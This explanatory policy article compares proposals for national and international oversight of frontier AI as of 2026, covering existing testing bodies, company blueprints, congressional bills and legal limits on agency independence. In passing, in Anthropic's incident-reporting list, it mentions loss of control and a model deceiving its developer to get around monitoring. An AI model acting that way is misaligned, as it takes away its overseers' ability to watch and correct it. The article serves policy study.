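# A national or an international agency for advanced AI: the policy debate and its effect on public attention

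## What an AI agency would do, and which bodies already exist

In the current policy debate, an AI agency is a body that would oversee the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Since 2023, heads of AI companies, legislators and United Nations officials have proposed one. Some want a national regulator with legal power over developers in its country. Others want an international body set up by several states, because a model that one country restricts can still come from another. The two groups overlap a good deal. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked a US Senate hearing in 2023 for a national licensing agency and now argues for an international organisation. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recommends new national law, and alongside it the committee asked for evidence on how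 Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three rival companies each chose an existing body as a template for an AI agency, according to the Axios column *Behind the Curtain*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft before it flies. He wants a US agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that US brokerages fund and that polices them under a federal agency's oversight. His version would start with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of market access. Sam Altman of OpenAI chose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. He would have the United States lead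 a forum that certifies countries and companies and uses access to models and markets to secure compliance. Axios noted that all three want the US to set the terms for a body with international reach, so the proposals don't divide clearly into national and international.

All three also limit their proposals to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier one year may not the next.

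### Seven functions

"Agency" covers at least seven different jobs, and a body can do some of them without the others.

The least intrusive function is research and risk assessment, which means working out what models can do and what harm could follow, then telling governments or the public. Setting standards is slightly more intrusive. A standard is a written account of how to do something properly, such as how to measure whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law, a contract or a large customer requires it.

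Testing means examining the model itself, and pre-release testing does so before the public can use it, either because the developer volunteers or because the law requires it. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives some idea of how this works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST in the US Commerce Department. Developers frequently hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see everything the model is able to do, including what it would normally refuse. Some of the work can take place in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of government may take part. Testing only produces information, so a bad result doesn't stop anything unless somebody has the power to act on it.

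Licensing provides that power in advance by requiring a developer to get government permission before it builds or releases a model. If a licence is needed only for release, the developer can still train a dangerous model and use it internally, whereas a training licence applies before that work starts. The Commons committee listed weak controls on training and internal use among ten gaps in British oversight.

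Unlike testing, inspection examines the company. Inspectors look at data centres, security and records to see whether the developer does what it has told the authorities it does. The agency enforces the other rules with penalties, either fines or an order to take a model off the market.

The last job is to coordinate a slowdown by getting several developers, and probably several states, to hold back at the same time from building more capable models. No single regulator can do this for the whole world. A company or country that stops alone may be overtaken by a rival, so a slowdown needs a shared limit, a way to check compliance and a response to breaches.

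Whatever an agency's job, someone has to decide which models it covers. Lawmakers usually do this with a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets the threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets a threshold ten times higher and places heavier duties on developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. A developer can estimate computation before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But computation is only a proxy for danger, because as training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it.

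Because the United States is a federation, California's law also raises the question of whether state laws would survive if Congress created a national regulator. A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Companies that dislike facing different rules in different states have an obvious reason to want it. Its effect would depend on whether Congress replaced the state laws with a strong regulator or with very little.

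None of the bodies cited as models for an AI agency does all seven jobs. Besides the three bodies that the company heads chose, the table includes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose scientists review climate research for governments.

| Function | FAA | NRC | FINRA | IAEA | IPCC |
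| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research and risk assessment | Yes | Yes | Some, on markets | Yes | Yes, from published work |
| Standards | Binding | Binding | Binding on members, with federal approval | Mostly advisory | Only methods for counting emissions |
| Testing | Oversees makers' tests | Reviews applicants' tests and analyses | Examines brokers, not products | Analyses nuclear samples | No |
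| Licensing | Yes | Yes | Registers firms and brokers | No | No |
| Inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where a state has agreed | No |
| Penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; can report a state to the UN Security Council | No |
| Coordinating a slowdown | Can ground aircraft under US authority | Can shut US reactors | No | Can check limits that states have agreed | No |

The bottom row of the table shows the fewest powers. The two American regulators can halt an activity at home, and the IAEA can check a limit that states have already accepted, but none of the five can impose a limit on countries. The table also shows how much the proposals differ from the bodies they are named after. Altman's "IAEA" would certify companies, which the real one does not do. Hassabis's "FINRA" would review models before release, whereas the real FINRA vets the firms and people who sell investments.

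### The bodies that exist in December 2026

Five public bodies already do some of this work for AI:

- CAISI evaluates models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards, according to the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release but has no legal power to make a company share one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out.
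- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines and seek a model's withdrawal from the market, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* sets out.
- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may publish assessments of existing research, but under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) those assessments must be "non-prescriptive".
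- The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in the same resolution, is a yearly meeting for discussion and has no power over states or companies.

Of the existing bodies, only the EU AI Office can compel a company to act. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Office can fine a company for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, a power that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm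 publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million.

Even so, the EU does not license these models. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the serious risks, but it does not need permission to release the model. The Commission plans to start with what it calls a technical compliance dialogue, in which officials and the developer discuss how the developer handles risk, and to use its formal powers only if that fails. The AI Office also cannot stop a company from training a model in California and selling it outside Europe.

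CAISI is much smaller than its place in the debate suggests. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although most of the debate took place under the old name. The change came after President Trump told federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By May 2026 the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. But it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that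 its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. A plan to move three of its senior officials there had already surfaced in October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Critics fear political interference with the office's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

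The US has a second arrangement alongside CAISI, and it is unclear how the two connect. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) observe in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and does not directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead, with NIST only consulted. The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

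The US government can still restrict American developers. It intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios called this improvised regulation, which seems fair. CAISI's mandate doesn't give it the power to do either, so that power came from elsewhere in the government.

Britain has the stronger testing body but the same legal gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give AISI access to models before release under voluntary agreements, Sandle reported for Reuters in August, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The Commons committee worries about what happens if companies stop cooperating. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to the next model or that a company will disclose an incident, and it provides no way to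 resolve a disagreement between AISI and a company about whether a model is safe.

In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), British ministers undertook to consider stronger protections through a cyber security bill already before Parliament. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that they then proposed a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. The clause was still a proposal when Smith wrote in late October. A month later, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, also urged nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

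The UN bodies have a far wider membership but no prospect of such powers. The scientific panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policy because they said doing so would politicise the evidence. Five days after the release, all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, which lasted two days. The Dialogue's mandate currently covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Neither body's remit includes military AI. China is setting up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish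 it. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is quite different from a regulator.

Any proposed agency raises two separate questions, who sits on it and what it may order. The Global Dialogue seats every UN member but can order nothing, while the EU AI Office answers to 27 countries and can act against a company based in none of them. Calling a body international describes its membership but gives little indication of its powers, and a national office may have no more authority than a research institute. The question of who sits on an agency also covers who pays for it and who appoints its staff. It therefore includes the fear of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. The agency's powers determine whether a developer that disagrees with it has to comply.

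## The case for a national regulator that can block a model

A national government can compel a company to obey by subpoenaing documents, suing, imposing fines and, where a statute allows, forbidding a sale. The IAEA and the UN's AI bodies can do none of this to a private firm. Most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American companies, so a single US statute would cover all of those. A treaty would need the consent of rival governments, and each government would then have to pass its own law before anyone could enforce the treaty against a developer. Even people who mainly want a treaty therefore have a reason to support a national law.

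That law may not come soon. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, complains that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an "amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". State legislatures have been quicker. California, New York and Illinois passed AI transparency laws in 2025 and early 2026, with Anthropic's support. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, points out that Congress and the president are still far from agreeing on what the government's role should be. She wants Congress to set up a bipartisan commission to work that out, and cites the commissions that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Neither a statute nor a treaty is close, but a statute still looks faster because it needs agreement within only one government.

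### From disclosure to a power to block

At present a developer decides for itself how much risk everyone else should bear. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objects that voluntary commitments of this kind are "not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Baird adds that industries rarely lobby for their own regulation, and thinks that when one does, the debate over whether to act should be over. That is a bit quick, since a company can have other reasons to want rules, such as burdening smaller rivals. (Anthropic's own proposal exempts smaller developers, which makes that particular motive less likely in its case.)

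Amodei did not always want a regulator to have the power to block models. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have missed the most important ones. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety rules. A fixed list of requirements could direct 95 percent of the compliance effort to items that turned out to matter very little and omit some of the biggest dangers. A company can rewrite its own rules much more easily than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required disclosure.

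Amodei attributes the change to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security, including in finance and critical infrastructure. He thinks biological risks may follow soon, and AI systems that act outside human control not long after. Mythos Preview is good evidence for regulating cyber risk, but weaker evidence that anyone can yet test reliably for loss of control. The lack of good tests was one of his reasons for waiting.

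Amodei chose the FAA as a model because he compares frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wants mandatory testing and auditing, and would let the government block or reverse a release.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing's own staff, and grounded it in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people. Certification did not make the aircraft safe, but the agency could take every one in the United States out of service at once. A government could do much the same to a model that customers reach through the developer's servers, but not to an open model once people had downloaded copies. The comparison with aviation is also limited because aircraft inspectors work from well-understood physics and a long record of accidents, whereas Anthropic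 itself calls the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "young".

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published in June, written mainly for the US federal government. It would apply to a developer that builds models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. The spending condition would cover a well-funded developer that has nothing on sale yet.

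A small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would escape regulation. Anthropic concedes that the computation needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on what a model can do. In the meantime, the agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

The duties concern only four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three. Anthropic chose them because they could plausibly cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm in the near term. Under this plan, an agency would have no authority over job losses or discrimination.

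Each developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for the four risks, and would name the executive responsible for it. Once a year, the developer would certify to the agency that it had followed its framework. Every six months, it would publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including any model used internally that is substantially riskier than its public ones. It would also publish a system card, a summary of the tests and their results, when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards.

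Developers would have to report serious incidents to the agency within 15 days. These include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a death or injury after loss of control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

Anthropic does not think self-assessment is enough, so its proposal would also require developers to work regularly with at least one independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the company. It would read the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models and question the developer, then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the company's risk estimate.

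A company could undermine this system by shopping around for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and that the industry pay for them through a common fund. It admits that no mature evaluation industry exists yet. Amodei leaves open who should do the testing in the long run. It could be a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, an arrangement he calls "regulatory markets".

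In the framework, Anthropic recommends banning intentionally false or misleading statements about compliance, protecting whistleblowers, and imposing civil fines on developers that skip evaluations, publish no safety framework or fail to report incidents. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. Anthropic proposes no prison terms and gives no figures for the fines.

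The power to stop a model appears only as a set of options. One version would let the agency act when it finds any of these violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards active.

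The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases it could make the developer restrict a model that is already in use.

Anthropic pairs these powers with safeguards, also optional, against an agency that overreaches or favours some developers. The agency might have to ask a court for any remedy instead of imposing it. It might be allowed to act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could get a fast appeal. Lawmakers could combine the powers and safeguards as they liked, so two countries could both say they had adopted the framework and end up with regulators of very different strength.

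### One model's path through the process

Suppose an American company called Northlight earns $2 billion a year from AI and trains a model, Heron, with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Northlight meets both conditions. Its staff test Heron for the four risks and find that, without safeguards, it would give a biology graduate real help with making a dangerous pathogen. They add filters, conclude that the remaining risk is low, and release Heron with a system card.

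Nobody in government has approved the release, and the framework doesn't require the independent review to happen before it. The agency might therefore learn what Heron can do on the same day as the public. The framework is much weaker than the FAA's rule, which requires certification first.

Two months later the evaluator's testers get past the filters in an afternoon, and the evaluator publishes a review rating the risk as significant. The agency now has grounds to act. If lawmakers chose the court option, it sues Northlight. Because the danger is imminent, it may also be able to restrict Heron for a set period, or longer if a judge upholds the restriction. If the agency wins, Northlight might have to pay a fine, limit who can use Heron for biology, and hold back its next model until the filters work.

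Suppose the evaluator finds nothing wrong, but government scientists at CAISI break the filters themselves. If the agency may act only on listed violations, so that officials can't invent a danger, it can't act on its own scientists' result even when they are right. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or hope that the evaluator looks again.

Amodei's essay is more forceful than the framework. He writes that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" after a third-party assessment, with protection against political favouritism. To be sure of blocking Heron before launch, a legislature would also have to require the evaluator to report first, and set a deadline so that the evaluator could not delay a release indefinitely.

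### Three designs in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed some designs that are weaker than Anthropic's and others that are much stronger. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. A year later Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, called for a new federal agency the same month and then announced his own bill.

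| Design | Trigger | Main powers | Penalties | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Bar further releases or restrict a released model after a listed violation | Fines that rise with global revenue | Company proposal |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | More than 10^26 operations | Compel testing and the handover of code, data and weights | At least $1 million a day | Introduced, not passed |
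| Sanders–Casar | Advanced AI; any listed "precursor" trait | Pause development, review plans, approve or refuse deployment | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Introduced, not passed |
| Khanna | Release of a model; self-improving AI | Certify models before release; bar self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist | Criminal penalties | Announced, not passed |

Hawley and Blumenthal would give the work to the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience with classified testing. Heron is over their threshold, so Northlight would have duties as soon as it took steps to start the training run. It would have to hand over Heron's code, training data and weights on request. Testers with the skills of sophisticated attackers would then try to break the model, and Northlight would get a formal report on the risks they found.

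After that, Northlight could release Heron even if the test results were terrible. The bill would make testing compulsory but give the government no veto, because it bars release only by developers that don't take part or don't supply what the department asks for.

The bill's stated purpose is to gather evidence for Congress. The energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days of enactment, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill covers a wide range of harms, including damage to competition and labour markets. It defines loss of control so broadly that any system behaving contrary to its instructions would count, including many with ordinary software faults. That definition would be a serious problem in a licensing law, but in a programme meant to gather evidence it would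 mostly make the report longer.

The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year. That would hurt Northlight, which has $2 billion in revenue, but would matter much less to a company the size of Google, although the bill sets no maximum.

The Sanders–Casar bill would probably make Heron illegal. It would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before building a model and get final approval before deploying it. The department would monitor models throughout their lives, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities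 and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

The hardest part of the bill to apply is the ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The libertarian magazine Reason is hostile to the bill but quotes its text closely. Its article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits, and that reckless violations, as well as intentional ones, would carry criminal penalties. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' press release stated that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and if so, the bill would outlaw models already in use.

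Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call. That is compatible with Reason's reading, because most AI systems are not frontier models. But the sponsors' summary seems to describe a department that would make frontier models safer by removing their dangerous abilities, while the text that Reason quotes bans having such a model at all. Heron's developer would want to know which applies, because it could risk 20 years in prison.

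Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and still wants one. He can see a case for a temporary pause but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

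Khanna (2026) asked for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes" to certify, before a model's release, that its developer can contain it. Containment would include a kill switch and a rule that the model needs human permission for rewriting. He also wanted mandatory insurance, and criminal penalties for anyone who releases a model without certification. Northlight would therefore have to prove to the government before launch that it can contain its model.

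By the end of September, Khanna was planning a Human Control Over AI Act. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reported that it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, and Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also described the ban as temporary. His list did not specify how independent the agency should be, and his two examples differ on that point. Congress created the nuclear commission as an independent body, while the FAA is part of the Transportation Department.

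None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records no action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Cappelletti reported that the Sanders–Casar bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. According to Reason, Casar is already talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with AI that builds better AI, and he thinks it might attract some Republicans.

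### The nuclear precedent

Critics of licensing often point to nuclear power. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s and almost none between 1979 and the late 2000s, and many people blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing in 1975. They argue that if a cautious regulator held back reactors, one could do more harm to AI, because a model may no longer be at the frontier after a six-month delay.

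The commission is only part of the explanation. Utilities were already cancelling orders when it opened, because growth in electricity demand had slowed and borrowing had become expensive. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 then turned much of the public against new plants. These causes are hard to separate from the cost of regulation, and the history doesn't show how many reactors a more lenient commission would have approved.

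But the NRC's caution did do harm, and some people who care about nuclear safety agree. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), an essay by the law professor Jud Mathews, describes a commission so hesitant about new technologies that companies came to depend on it to decide what was safe, and many lost the training and habits needed to analyse risk themselves. This problem is less obvious than slow growth. An AI developer that needed only official approval might put its effort into getting it and cut back the safety research that only the developer can do.

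Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and he worries that drug regulators will hold up medicines that AI helps to discover. For AI itself, he proposes keeping the rules narrow. The framework also helps because the developer does not have to wait for a permit. If the agency does nothing, the model stays on the market, whereas nobody can build a reactor while the NRC is still deciding on the application. The developer also makes the first assessment of the risk, so it has to keep its own experts.

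These replies don't help the other designs as much. Sanders and Casar would require a developer to go to the government twice, and Khanna would require certification before every release, so a slow or understaffed agency could stop the industry without refusing anyone. Even the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could cause delay, because it sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't specify how much of the programme a developer must complete before it may release a model.

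Supporters of strict approval could answer that the delay is partly intended, because six months of lost sales matters little if a model might cause a catastrophe. Sanders thinks it is irresponsible to let companies continue when their own leaders admit they are losing control. How strongly the nuclear comparison counts against a regulator therefore depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Amodei thinks today's models are closer to aircraft than to nuclear material, though he expects that this may change, "perhaps relatively soon", and that stricter rules might then be necessary.

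### Control by the president

The other main objection is that a president could use the agency to punish companies he dislikes and protect those he favours. For most of the last century, Congress's standard safeguard was to put a regulator under a group of commissioners whom the president could fire only for cause, meaning neglect of duty or misconduct, not a disagreement about policy. The Supreme Court had approved that arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

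On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court held that he could, because the president must be able to remove at will officials who exercise his executive power. The majority argued that voters can hold a president responsible for an agency only if the president controls it, and that agencies outside the president's control often end up more obedient to Congress. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

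The decision dealt only with the Federal Trade Commission, but it would almost certainly apply to an AI regulator with real powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treats issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as uses of executive power. A body that could block Heron would do at least one of these. The same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection from removal, but it relied on the central bank's distinctive history, and a new AI agency would have no comparable history. Congress could probably still protect the members of a panel that only gave advice.

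The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed an AI Regulatory Commission with about five members, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. He would like it to be independent, but he doubts that Congress can now make it so. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) suggests instead that the president publicly promise to remove members only for cause, though he acknowledges that nobody could enforce the promise. It is hard to rely much on such a pledge, because Trump had already fired a sitting NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, before the Court ruled, as The Regulatory Review notes.

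Congress could also forbid the agency to act without a minimum number of members present, or require a supermajority vote so that at least one member from the minority party has to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. That would be a problem for a regulator whose main purpose is to stop a dangerous model in time.

The ruling has limited bearing on the bills already before Congress, because neither offered independence from the president. Hawley and Blumenthal would put their programme under the energy secretary, and Sanders and Casar would create a new cabinet department. Presidents could fire cabinet secretaries at will long before 2026.

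The safeguards Anthropic proposes don't depend on the agency's head being independent of the president. A president could fire the head but not the federal judge who would have to approve a ban, and the evaluator would work outside the government. If the agency may act only on listed violations, officials would need a published finding, or a flaw in the evaluation, before they could act against a company. Developers have less protection now. In the summer of 2026, the government restricted access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without a law written for that purpose.

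The agency could still abuse its power in some ways. Someone has to judge whether an evaluator was qualified and had enough access, and the agency could use those judgments to reject an evaluation that cleared a company it disliked. A provisional order could also do serious damage before a court overturned it, because a few weeks off the market is a long time for a frontier model.

Favouritism is harder to prevent than persecution. A company that the agency sues can defend itself in court, but if the president tells the agency to leave a favoured company alone, there may be no case for a judge to hear. Anthropic proposes requiring equal treatment, but the appeal it describes is for developers that want to challenge a remedy, and a favoured company would have no remedy to challenge.

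The best protection against that may be the states. Anthropic wants Congress to override state law only if it passes a federal regime at least as strict as the framework, and then only for the functions that the federal agency takes over. Complying with the federal rules would not shield a company from lawsuits under state law. So if a president protected Northlight, and Heron then did serious harm, the victims could still sue. But by then states might have lost the power to require their own catastrophic-risk tests, and a lawsuit would come only after the harm.

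## The case for a standards office or an industry-funded body

Before an agency can block a dangerous model, someone has to show that it is dangerous, and most of the people who can do so are employed by the companies that build the models. The tests are also immature. Models soon reach the top scores on a benchmark, which then can't be used to distinguish between them, and a result may no longer hold if the developer updates the model a week later. Some proposals therefore start with an office that tests models and writes standards, or with a private body that the industry pays for and the government supervises. Stronger powers would come later, if at all, once the tests were good enough to justify them.

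The main argument for a standards office or an industry-funded body is that it can learn which tests work before they become law. A licensing agency created now would have to turn today's tests into binding rules, and developers would then work to pass them, even the bad ones. A standards office can drop a poor test in a few weeks. Companies may also share more with people who can't punish them, and a private body could offer salaries closer to the industry's. These arguments support starting with a modest body, but they don't show that it should stay modest once it can measure the risks well.

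### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a short blueprint for a federal law, gives CAISI the central role. Congress would make the office permanent, fund it, and give it classified computers and the freedom to hire quickly at competitive salaries. Large developers would publish their safety frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year, report serious incidents and secure their unreleased model weights. Once CAISI had enough skilled staff, the most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before release.

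CAISI could recommend fixes after that evaluation, but it could not stop the release. Suppose it tested Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, and broke its filters. Northlight would have to publish the finding and its response, but could then launch Heron anyway. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for finishing the test, even because of a staff shortage, Northlight could launch without waiting. The publicity would have some effect, since few hospitals or banks would want a model whose filters a federal office had just broken. OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from lawsuits when a model does severe harm.

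OpenAI calls its route to a national law "reverse federalism". States first pass matching laws, and Congress then adopts their common content for the whole country. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, makes the case for this in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. California required disclosure, New York took much the same approach, and Illinois added independent audits. Even if Congress never acts, a developer that sells in all three states has to meet their rules, so matching laws become a national standard in practice.

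OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Lehane also warns states against adding to the common core or running highly technical reviews of their own. States could therefore adopt the standard but not strengthen it, which is acceptable only if the standard is already strong enough.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews OpenAI's text provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She doubts that the existing rules match as well as OpenAI suggests, because their definitions, thresholds and reporting formats differ. Her larger worry is that if Congress does everything at once, state laws that already work will disappear before their replacement can function. Congress can displace state law with one clause, but evaluation methods, workable definitions and a supply of qualified auditors will take years to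 develop. She cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Khan considers an evaluator that can't withhold permission closer to a "well-funded government red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. She thinks this is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit after a disaster can't undo it. Granting permission automatically at the deadline makes the problem worse, since CAISI would lose its say whenever it was busiest. Without any deadline, though, an underfunded office could hold up every release, which is the complaint about nuclear licensing. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which seems to address both concerns.

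### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have twice put similar ideas into draft legislation. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July they introduced a much shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which leaves out the draft's material on jobs, cybersecurity and research. It also leaves out whistleblower protection, which Obernolte has proposed in a separate bill.

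| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs it | CAISI's director | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Large developers | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| Very large developers | No such tier | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
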